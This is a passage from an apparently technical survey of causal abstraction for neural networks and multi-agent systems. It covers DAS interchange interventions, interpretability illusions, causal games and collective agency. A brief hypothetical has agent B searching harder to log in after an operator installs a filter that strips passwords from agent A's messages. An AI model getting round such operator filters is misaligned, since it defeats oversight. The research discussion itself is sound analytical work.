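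*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to larger language models. It introduced Boundless DAS, which learns how many coordinates to use for each variable, so experimenters don't have to try each number by hand, and applied it to Alpaca. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

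Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares DAS with other ways of locating a variable. One copies the whole activation vector, and another learns which neurons to copy. Two more compute features without using the hypothesis, then learn which of those features to copy. One of these uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

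In the multiple-choice task, well-chosen pairs of questions can separate two variables, the position of the right answer and its label. The base question asks for the colour of a brown box, and "brown" is option D. In the source question, the right answer might be the second of four choices labelled P, Q, R and S. After the copy, the network should output B, the base question's second label, if the copied part holds the position, and Q if it holds the label. In the arithmetic task, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. The sum 17 + 25 carries a 1 and 30 + 47 doesn't, so copying this variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the output from 42 to 32.

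The table gives interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, as an average over layers with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the answer | Carried 1 | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 75% (83%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 68% (80%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) | 62% (74%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 64% (72%) |
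| Whole activation vector | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 53% (62%) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS does best and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons. They don't find the first result surprising, because DAS is the only one of these methods that builds its features to fit the high-level model. The full set of models and variables includes a few exceptions. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, selecting neurons scored 33% for the carried 1 and DAS scored 31%, though all the scores there were close to chance.

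The poor results on the carried 1 are hard to interpret because, as Mueller and colleagues suggest, the models may have no such variable or may represent it in a form that no rotation can isolate. More flexible maps could find the variable in the second case, and there is some evidence that they help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on an open competition built on the benchmark, describes substantial improvements on this track from methods that use non-linear functions.

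Researchers were still using DAS with a rotation as a standard tool in 2026. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how language models choose pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama handles quantities that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds a step after the search, linking two inputs whenever swaps between them work in both directions and then looking for groups of inputs that are almost all linked to one another. This separates the inputs that the account explains from those it doesn't. A 90% accurate account of the adding network, for example, might fail at random or every time the first two numbers add up to more than 9.

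### When the map does the work

The competition's results could mean that networks hold some variables in a non-linear form, or that a flexible enough map lets even a false account pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second explanation is a serious possibility.

Sutter and colleagues call the function that re-expresses a network's activations before the swap an alignment map. In DAS this map is a rotation, but the definition of abstraction requires only that it be reversible. They prove that without further limits on the map, and under assumptions they consider mild, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

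The adding network illustrates how this can happen. Suppose it never computes the sum of the first two numbers. After a swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the account still predicts 12. A sufficiently complicated map can detect this combination of coordinates, compute the answer, 12, and convert the coordinates back into activations from which the network outputs 12. The account then passes the test, even though the map did the addition that the account attributes to the network.

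The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
- every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so that the map can recover the input;
- from every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output, so that the map always has somewhere to send a swapped state;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer;
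- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem covers only swapped values that some input could produce, but those are the ones researchers normally test. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

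Their experiments test whether such maps can be learned. They repeated the test on matching pairs of objects with three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one like that in DAS, and a reversible neural network. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with the linear map, as it had in 2023, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the reversible network. The earlier finding about where the tested network holds the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

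However, the account about the first object's identity failed, staying near 50% with all three maps. When the researchers trained the neural-network map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%. The perfect map in the proof thus seems to require a great deal of memorisation, which this map didn't have the capacity for.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from different stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". In the account being tested, the model first works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to pick the name. The map could use half of a layer's coordinates for this one yes-or-no variable, and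 it was trained on a million swaps.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the neural-network map aligned the account with the two smaller models as well, and it reached 100% on models of every size before they had any training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every step from the start. A model that can't do a task obviously isn't doing it by the method in the account, so these scores are no evidence about the models at all. (They also go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.)

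One reply is to require the map to be linear, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned some of the task too. A linear map can also miss concepts that networks encode non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are encoded this way. In such cases, a failed search is weak evidence against the simplified account. They advise choosing the map case by case and, without good reason to expect a linear encoding, reporting how accuracy trades off against the map's complexity.

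Another reply is to test on new inputs, but the result can depend heavily on which parts of them are new. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even the complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This seems to me the best evidence in the paper that the method can distinguish real structure from memorisation, though it comes from one task and one model size. Similarly, the private test set for this kind of sentence in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

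An untrained network also provides a useful baseline for the trained network's score. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks using the matching task, whose inputs have 16 dimensions. Its accuracy did not exceed chance on small networks, but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took this as confirmation that a large random network contains structure that a search can exploit. Even a rotation can therefore produce an inflated score, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores is more informative than the trained network's score alone. A large gap shows that training produced something the account can use, but it doesn't rule out another account that would do equally well.

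### Swaps that work through a dormant path

A swap can also mislead when the map is only a rotation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying a subspace can change a network's output as if an input feature had changed, even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the feature.

Suppose one layer of a network has two coordinates. The first is 1 when an input has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, and the output changes if it goes above 0.4, but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The network processes the feature elsewhere. The base input lacks the feature and is at (0, 0), while the source input has it and is at (1, 0). Copying either coordinate alone from the source run into the base run leaves the output unchanged, because no later layer uses the first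 and the second is 0 in both runs.

Rotating the coordinates by 45° lets us copy only the component along the diagonal, which is 1/√2 for the source and 0 for the base. After we copy it and rotate back, the base is at (0.5, 0.5). Its second coordinate is now above 0.4, so the output changes as it would if the input had the feature. A search that rewards correct outputs will favour this diagonal, although the diagonal combines a coordinate that has no effect with one that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call the second a dormant parallel pathway.

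The example also weakens the usual argument for interchange interventions. The component along the diagonal took a value it has on a real input, but the network as a whole ended up in a state that no ordinary input produces.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagree with this diagnosis. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion, so a method for detecting illusions could reject explanations that both sides would accept. They also attribute the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. Still, they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

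Sutter and colleagues observe that the dispute partly depends on what "cause" means. The diagonal qualifies if a cause is anything whose manipulation changes the output, but not if a cause has to carry the feature's effect in ordinary runs. The first meaning may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network, but an explanation of how the network normally works needs the second. Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful, and they don't reject subspace swaps in general. In the two-coordinate example, one could check whether the second coordinate ever leaves 0 on ordinary inputs.

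### More than one account can pass

Even when a swap uses only ordinary pathways, several accounts may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem in small networks that learn logical functions. According to Sutter and colleagues, the paper shows that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

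Suppose one layer of the adding network holds the three numbers in separate neurons, and the next layer adds them all at once. Rotating the first two coordinates can produce a new coordinate proportional to their sum. Copying this coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) changes the first two neurons from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5, and the output is 12. For any pair of inputs, the output will be the source's first two numbers plus the base's third, as the account with *S* predicts. The same method also works for the last two numbers, and for the first and third. Three incompatible accounts of which two numbers the network adds first therefore all score 100%, even though the network adds all three at once.

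The replies to Sutter and colleagues' objection don't solve this problem, because the map is a rotation, works on untried inputs, and would fail on most networks with random weights. It would still be a mistake to conclude from a perfect score that the network adds the first two numbers before adding the third. If three agents pool their estimates, an experimenter could make the same mistake about which two combine theirs first.

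To support a claim about order, researchers need to test rival accounts on the same layer and find that some fail. If an earlier layer had already replaced the first two numbers with their sum, no swap in the tested layer could change the second number separately from the first. The account that starts with the last two numbers would then fail, and so would any attempt to find the first number by itself. In the matching network, the 100% score showed that the account was compatible with the network, but it took the failed attempt to find the first object's identity to show that the network had discarded information a rival account would need.

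## How are agents' strategies put into a causal model?

The tests on a single network assume that the parts the experimenter leaves alone keep working by the same rules, but this assumption can fail among agents. Suppose an operator installs the filter that deletes passwords from agent A's messages. The small causal model of A and B then predicts that B will log in 3 times out of 10, the rate at which B finds the password on its own. But if B knows about the filter before the run and searches harder, it will log in more often. The model's prediction is then wrong even though its arrows are right, because the change in A's function led to a change in B's.

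An ordinary causal model can represent this change if B reads about the filter during the run, since the notice is then one more input to B's function. It cannot represent the change if B's developers retrain B or rewrite its instructions after hearing about the filter. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, point out that games break the standard assumption that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent of one another, because players choose their strategies with other players' strategies and payoffs in mind.

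### Strategies as variables

Their framework, the causal game, has three kinds of variable:

- Chance variables follow fixed probabilities, as in an ordinary causal model.
- Decision variables belong to agents. The arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.
- Payoff variables are numbers, and each agent is assumed to care about the expected total of its own.

A decision has no function or probabilities until the agent picks a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent might see. If an agent makes only one decision, this rule is its whole strategy.

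Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable. The mechanism variable's value is the decision rule for a decision, and the numbers that set the probabilities for a chance or payoff variable. An arrow from a mechanism variable to an agent's strategy means the agent takes that mechanism into account when choosing the strategy.

The last ingredient is a rationality relation for each decision. It takes the values of the other mechanism variables and returns the set of rules that the agent might choose. The relation has to return a set because an agent can be indifferent between several rules. The usual choice is the best response:

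*r*(other mechanisms) = all rules that give the agent its highest expected payoff, given those mechanisms

If each agent makes one decision, a set of strategies that satisfies every agent's best-response relation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A causal model needs an arrow from a mechanism to an agent's strategy only if the mechanism is relevant to that strategy, meaning that changing it, with the other mechanisms held fixed, can change the set of rules the agent might choose. For example, once an employer's hiring rule is known, the employer's payoffs don't affect a job applicant's best response. Hammond and colleagues prove that, for best responses, one can find the relevant mechanisms from the graph of the game alone, without knowing the payoffs.

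### One game with three solutions

A textbook game called "battle of the sexes" shows what happens when two strategies depend on each other. Suppose agents A and B each pick a file format, JSON or CSV, without seeing the other's choice. They can work together only if the formats match, but A prefers JSON and B prefers CSV. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B picks JSON | B picks CSV |
|---|---|---|
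| A picks JSON | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A picks CSV | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that A picks JSON, and *q* the probability that B does. A's expected payoff is 2*q* from JSON and 1 − *q* from CSV. These are equal when *q* = 1/3, so A's best response is JSON if *q* is above 1/3, CSV if it is below, and any *p* if it equals 1/3. B's expected payoff is *p* from JSON and 2(1 − *p*) from CSV. These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so B's best response is JSON if *p* is above 2/3, CSV if it is below, and any *q* if it equals 2/3.

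If A always picks JSON, so does B, and A then has no reason to change. The same goes for CSV. If A randomises, it must be indifferent, so *q* must be 1/3. But then B is randomising too, so *p* must be 2/3. That gives three equilibria and no others:

- Both always pick JSON, for payoffs of 2 and 1.
- Both always pick CSV, for payoffs of 1 and 2.
- A picks JSON with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The formats match only 4/9 of the time, and each agent expects 2/3.

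In the causal game, each agent's choice has an arrow to both payoffs but not to the other agent's choice. The cycle is between the strategies, because each agent's strategy depends on the other's. The model therefore has three solutions, even though every payoff is known and every arrow is correct.

Unrolling the game over time removed the cycle between actions in repeated games, but it doesn't remove this cycle if both strategies are in place before the first round. One could instead model how the agents arrived at their strategies, for example by including each step of their training. Hammond and colleagues describe an existing framework, settable systems, that does something similar by specifying the procedure that picks one equilibrium. Causal games leave this procedure out, so they need less information but give less definite answers.

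A game can also have no solution of this kind. Hammond and colleagues show that if agents randomise separately at each decision, an equilibrium is guaranteed when every agent remembers its past moves and everything it knew when it made them, but not in general. Language-model agents often fail to meet this condition in long runs because they lose the early part when their context fills up.

### What would B do if A changed?

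Asking what an intervention would do can mean at least two things, which Hammond and colleagues separate by whether the agents can respond. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable in the model after the agents have settled on their strategies, and they don't adjust. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable before the agents choose their strategies, and they know about it when they choose.

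| Change | Probability that B picks JSON |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 or 1/3 |
| Someone makes A pick CSV, after strategies are settled | 1, 0 or 1/3 |
| Someone fixes A's strategy as "always CSV", and B knows | 0 |
| A's payoff for matching on JSON rises from 2 to 3, and both know | 1, 0 or 1/4 |

Making A pick CSV without B's knowledge has no effect on B in any of the equilibria. Openly fixing A's strategy does affect B. B's new behaviour is then certain, but it is unclear how much it has changed, because B may previously have used JSON always, never or a third of the time.

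The last row, where both agents randomise, is odder. With a payoff of 3, A is indifferent when 3*q* = 1 − *q*, or *q* = 1/4. B's payoffs haven't changed, so *p* stays at 2/3. Changing A's payoff therefore changes B's strategy but not A's. I doubt that real agents would adjust like this. B is indifferent at *p* = 2/3, so it has no reason of its own to change *q*. If *q* stayed at 1/3, A would switch to JSON every time and B would follow. Comparing equilibria before and after a change doesn't describe how agents get from one to the other, and the model doesn't rule out a jump from matching on JSON to matching on CSV.

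Hammond and colleagues accordingly define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one member for each equilibrium. One can then ask whether something holds in every equilibrium, report the highest and lowest values, or put a probability on each equilibrium if there is some basis for it. This also complicates abstraction. The condition for a faithful high-level model compares one probability distribution with another, and here each model may give several. (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* defines abstraction for models with mechanism variables.)

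Their main example is a job market with numbers attached. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university, which costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. A job is worth 5 to the worker. The firm's automated hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard one. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

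- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker expects 5.
- Hard workers go half the time and lazy ones never do. The firm hires every graduate and 4/5 of the rest. The worker expects 4.
- Everyone goes, and the firm hires graduates but takes a non-graduate at most 3/5 of the time. The worker expects 3.5.

If we observe that a worker went to university, the first equilibrium is ruled out and the worker's expected payoff is 4 or 3.5. If someone secretly forces the worker to go, the first equilibrium is possible again. The firm never meets a graduate in that equilibrium, so the equilibrium is consistent with any way the firm might treat one. The worker's payoff could therefore be anything from −1.5, if the firm rejects graduates, to 3.5, if it hires them.

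Now suppose a lottery openly sends half of all workers to university. A degree then carries no information, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25. This pre-policy intervention has a single outcome, although the original game had three kinds of equilibrium. Observing the original game could not have revealed that outcome, because workers don't choose by lottery in any of the three.

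The wide range after the secret intervention comes from a situation that never arises in ordinary play. A stricter notion of rationality can narrow such ranges. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, one warehouse robot fulfils orders quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees which it does and decides whether to patrol for breakages. The first robot gets 5 for a quick order and 2 for a slow one, but moving quickly breaks something a third of the time, which subtracts 3. A patrol repairs any breakage and blocks the order half the time. The second robot gets 6 if everything ends up intact and loses 1 if it patrols.

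In one equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols whatever the first does. The first robot gets 1.5, against 1 if it slowed down. If an intervention made the first robot go slowly, the second would still patrol in this equilibrium, even though nothing breaks at low speed and patrolling would leave it 1 worse off. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring each agent to choose well in every part of the game that can be solved separately, including parts that are never reached. The second robot would then not patrol when the first goes slowly, so the first would prefer to go slowly and earn 2 instead of 1.5. Requiring subgame perfection therefore changes both the predicted effect of the intervention and the behaviour we'd expect without one. It rules out none of the three equilibria in the file-format example, because both agents choose at once.

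Counterfactuals about a particular run also depend on how the model represents an agent's randomising. Suppose B randomised and happened to pick JSON, and we ask what B would have picked if A's payoff had been 3, which would have made *q* 1/4 instead of 1/3. If B draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks JSON whenever it is below *q*, the number must have been below 1/3, and the chance that it was also below 1/4, so that B would still have picked JSON, is 3/4. If B instead makes a separate draw for each strategy, the chance is only 1/4. Both versions produce the same behaviour in every experiment on B's probabilities. Hammond and colleagues use separate draws by convention when nobody knows how the agent randomises.

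The other choice is how much to infer from the equilibrium that occurred about the one that would have occurred. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute every strategy from scratch, which they call the simplicity principle. They also describe a "closest possible world" principle, which keeps as much as possible of what the observation revealed. If both agents used JSON, most people would probably say that they'd still have used it had A liked it even more. But recomputing from scratch leaves all three answers open.

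All the numbers above are calculated for agents that play best responses and know the game's payoffs and probabilities. The Qwen agents that kept alternating in Harmony, where A always gives a higher payoff, would not fit this description. The framework doesn't require best responses, because a rationality relation can also describe an agent that settles for a payoff close to the best, or one that acts at random. But researchers would then have to find out empirically which relation their agents follow.

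### Building a game from a causal model

In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) examine what groups of agents could bring about, regardless of what the agents want. They use a concurrent game structure without payoffs, which lists the states a system can be in, the moves each agent has in each state, and the next state for every combination of moves. A strategy specifies what an agent does after each possible sequence of states.

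They construct such a game from a causal model and one setting of its random inputs:

1. Divide the model's variables into agent variables, which agents control, and environment variables.
2. Order the agents by the causal graph. An agent whose variable lies further along the graph moves later, and agents at the same level move together.
3. Treat the possible values of an agent's variable as its moves. Choosing a move is an intervention that sets the variable, whatever its equation would have given.
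4. Create a state for each combination of moves made so far, and use the remaining equations to work out what is true in it.

One example is a car controlled by a human driver and a driving assistant, with a separate system that detects obstacles. The human brakes only if there is an obstacle and they are paying attention. The assistant keeps driving only if the human does and the detector reports no obstacle. The car crashes if there is an obstacle and neither the human nor the assistant brakes.

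When there is an obstacle and the human is distracted, the human and the detector move first, which gives four combinations. The assistant then brakes or drives on, which gives eight. Including the starting state, the game has 13 states (1 + 4 + 8). One path through the game represents what happens in the causal model, where the detector signals, the human drives on, the assistant brakes and there is no crash. The other paths represent what would happen if one or more agents acted differently.

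The construction connects two ideas of responsibility. Some researchers hold a group of agents responsible for an outcome if the group caused it, and others if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it. According to Kerkhove's summary, a group is a but-for cause of an outcome in the causal model exactly when it had a strategy to prevent that outcome in the game. In the car example, the detector is a but-for cause of the safe result, because if it had stayed silent, the assistant would have driven on and the car would have crashed. The distracted human isn't a cause, because the car would still have been safe if the human had braked.

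Working with groups also helps with duplicated causes. If two agents post the same password, the pair of posts is a but-for cause of the login, and the two agents together could have prevented it. Kerkhove and her co-authors prove a similar but more complicated result for the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. That definition allows some other variables to be held at their actual values while the group's actions change, and it requires that no smaller group meets the same condition.

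Both results assume that all the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. In the game itself, the assistant is free to brake without a signal, so the detector can guarantee a crash by staying silent only if the assistant sticks to its rule. The equivalence therefore depends on holding fixed the strategies of agents outside the group, which is the assumption that causal games were designed to drop. If those agents would have learned of the change and adapted, having a strategy in this sense doesn't mean that the group could have prevented the outcome.

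As a concurrent game structure, the file-format game has a starting state and four others. The structure shows that neither agent can ensure a match alone but that the two can together. It doesn't show which format they would pick. Kerkhove and her co-authors mention that one could add payoffs, but leave this for later work.

The causal model must be deterministic and have no cycles, and each variable must have finitely many values. Fixing the random inputs makes a model of language-model agents deterministic, but each setting of those inputs then gives a separate game. Kerkhove expects that properly extending the approach to probabilities will be difficult, since concurrent game structures are also deterministic, and suggests that another kind of game may be needed.

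### Abstracting first or building first

The number of states in these games grows quickly with the number of agents. If 20 agents each choose yes or no, the final stage alone has over a million (2²⁰) states. Lespérance, De Giacomo and colleagues argue that as such games get more complex, abstraction becomes very important for explaining how a game evolves and for reasoning about strategies.

One could build a large game from the causal model and then simplify the game, or simplify the causal model first and then build a small game from it. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* that both methods produce the same model.

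The two reviewers and the decider that approves only when both scores are 2 illustrate this. If all three are agents, the detailed game has 28 states: 1 at the start, 9 after the reviewers move and 18 after the decider does. Merging the states that differ only in whether a score is 0 or 1 leaves 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. Alternatively, we can first replace each score with "is it 2?", which gives a causal model with three yes-or-no variables. The game built from that model has the same 13 states, so someone who needs only the small game doesn't have to construct the large one.

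These games have no payoffs, so the result concerns what agents can do. It does not guarantee that agents who choose strategies based on payoffs would choose corresponding strategies in the two games.

The second result is more directly useful for explaining influence. If one variable depends causally on another in the abstract model, there is a corresponding dependency in the detailed one. This result fits Kerkhove's earlier proposal to judge definitions of abstraction by how causal relations carry over between models. Kerkhove had complained that no formal results showed Beckers and Halpern's definition to be a good one.

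In an exact abstraction where each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, if *X* affects *Y* in the high-level model, then *X*'s cluster should affect *Y*'s cluster in the low-level model. Suppose that changing *X*, with the other causes of *Y* held fixed, changes *Y* in the high-level model. The settings before and after the change each translate some low-level intervention. Because the abstraction is exact, the two low-level interventions must lead to states that translate into different values of *Y*. Those states therefore differ somewhere in *Y*'s cluster, and this difference must come from *X*'s cluster because the interventions set only that cluster differently.

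The argument shows that something in the first cluster affects something in the second, but it doesn't identify either one. For example, if a high-level model has an arrow from team 1's average to team 2's average, it follows only that at least one member of team 1 influences at least one member of team 2. The argument fails if the high-level model is wrong about either of the two interventions, so an arrow in an approximate model needs a separate check.

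Even an exact abstraction can leave out real influences between agents. Suppose a coordinating agent picks "go" or "wait" at random and tells A and B, who both do as they are told. The coordinator influences both of them. If we don't care about interventions on the coordinator, we can drop it and keep an exact model in which A and B respond to the same random input. In this model, no agent influences another. A reader might conclude that A and B act together by chance or by habit, and would miss the one agent whose removal could stop them from acting together.

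Merging values can hide influence even between agents that stay in the model. Suppose the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's score before sending its own. If it likes the work, it sends a 2. Otherwise it copies the first reviewer's score, capped at 1. Changing the first score from 0 to 1 can change the second from 0 to 1, so the first reviewer influences the second. The high-level model records only whether each score is 2, and whether the second score is 2 depends only on whether that reviewer likes the work. The model is therefore exact without an arrow between the reviewers. It predicts every approval correctly, but someone using it to check whether the reviewers work independently would get the wrong answer.

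## When can several agents be described as one?

A high-level model can also merge the agents themselves. People do this informally when they say that a country wants something or that a company is trying a new strategy. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) work out when such a description is correct. They call a group a collective agent if we can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as one agent's rational pursuit of a goal. The group needs no leader, and its members may want different things. Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems could together form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone.

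### What counts as an agent

The theory needs a definition of "agent" that applies to both a group and a single program. Jørgensen and colleagues start from causal games, in which a mechanism variable can stand for an agent's strategy. They represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

A context is a setting of every mechanism variable except the agent's own, so it specifies how everything else works, including the other agents' strategies. For each context *c*, the rationality relation from the previous section gives the set *R*(*c*) of strategies that an agent with that utility function might choose. Let *F*(*c*) be the strategy that the mechanism actually produces. The mechanism is an agent, relative to that relation and that utility function, if

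*F*(*c*) ∈ *R*(*c*) for every context *c*

If the relation is the best response, behaviour that is optimal only in the circumstances that happen to hold is not enough.

This builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly and blocks it isn't an agent, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the mouse learns that someone has changed the 0.9 to 0.1, it will go left instead.

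But without some restriction on the utility function, the rock also counts as an agent. If every outcome has the same utility, every strategy has the highest expected utility, so any mechanism counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that describing something this way makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts, given the same observations. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it blocks the pipe in the same way whatever else changes.

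The added condition restricts only the behaviour, not the utility function, so a constant utility can still satisfy it. Suppose agent B switches to an arbitrary new strategy whenever agent A's instructions change. B's behaviour varies with the context, and a constant utility makes any variation rational, so B is formally a non-trivial agent. A claim about B is informative only if it specifies a utility function that rules out some behaviour.

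### Translating strategies

A mechanized abstraction extends the earlier condition for a faithful model to models with mechanism variables. As in a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables. The state map τ works as before, but the intervention map ω now translates settings of mechanism variables, such as strategies. This map can be undefined for some settings, and the high-level model doesn't cover those.

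Because strategies can depend on one another, a model may have several equilibria after an intervention. Let *S*(*i*) be the set of low-level equilibria after intervention *i*, and let *P*ₛ be the distribution over low-level states in equilibrium *s*. With stars for the high-level counterparts, the condition is

{τ(*P*ₛ) : *s* ∈ *S*(*i*)} = {*P*\*ₜ : *t* ∈ *S*\*(ω(*i*))} for every covered intervention *i*

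Under each covered intervention, the translated outcomes of the low-level equilibria must be exactly the outcomes of the high-level equilibria. If there are two possible outcomes, a high-level model fails if it predicts only one of them or adds a third. Doing nothing is always one of the covered interventions. The abstraction is strong if every setting of a high-level mechanism is the translation of some low-level setting.

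On this account, a group of agents acts as one agent if a mechanized abstraction represents the group with a single high-level mechanism that meets the definition of an agent.

An intervention on a cluster has to set all the mechanisms in it. If the cluster is a team of five agents, the condition covers only replacing all five strategies at once, so someone who plans to retrain or shut down one agent while the other four adapt still needs the detailed model.

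### An actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does. In actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version in which the actor's payoff is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's payoff is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward, although the system as a whole appears to be.

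This caused problems for methods that infer an AI system's incentives from its causal graph. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one reasonable-looking graph treats the critic as the only agent. Under the standard analysis, that graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence its environment, which is wrong in any practical sense. Kenton and colleagues proposed that a model with a single reward-seeking agent is an accurate but less detailed description of the system, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is.

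Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. The system receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, and otherwise receives nothing. An accurate critic works out the expected rewards:

value of action 0 = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

value of action 1 = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

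The actor picks action 1. The high-level model drops the critic and both payoffs, leaving one agent that tries to maximize reward. That agent compares the same two numbers and also picks action 1.

The match has to hold when the environment changes. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the critic's values to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0, as a reward-maximiser would. The same argument works for any probabilities, provided both models break ties the same way. The abstraction also covers interventions that set the actor's choice directly. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the single-agent model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the pair.

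The abstraction doesn't cover interventions on the critic, which has no counterpart in the high-level model. Suppose an engineer freezes the critic's values at 0.26 and 0.66 before the reward probabilities are swapped. The actor will keep picking action 1, which now has an expected reward of 0.34, although action 0 would bring 0.74. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the abstraction, but someone who knew only that "the system maximises reward" would predict the wrong action.

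The result also depends on how the critic chooses among strategies that are equally good for it. Its payoff depends only on its estimate for the action the actor takes. Suppose the actor always picks action 0, and the critic correctly values that action at 0.26 but undervalues action 1 at 0.1. This error doesn't lower the critic's payoff because the actor never takes action 1, and the actor has no reason to switch. Both are playing best responses, yet the system keeps choosing the worse action. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by specifying a critic that is accurate about both actions. The single-agent description may therefore fail for a real system whose critic has had little experience of the alternatives.

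### Why a shared goal is not enough

Agents with the same goal do not necessarily behave as one. The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues developed for finding agents relies on the assumption that they do. Given a human and a robot that share a payoff, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which its developers regard as a mistake.

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two agents that share a payoff but don't form a single best-responding agent. Each agent picks 0 or 1, neither can randomise, and both receive the payoff in the table.

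| | Second agent picks 0 | Second agent picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent picks 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each agent does best to match the other's choice, so both picking 0 and both picking 1 are equilibria. A single agent controlling both choices would compare all four pairs and pick 1 for both. The low-level model, with two agents, therefore has two possible outcomes, while the high-level model, with one agent, has only one, so the condition fails. Both agents would prefer the outcome where both pick 1, but if both pick 0, neither can reach it by changing only its own choice.

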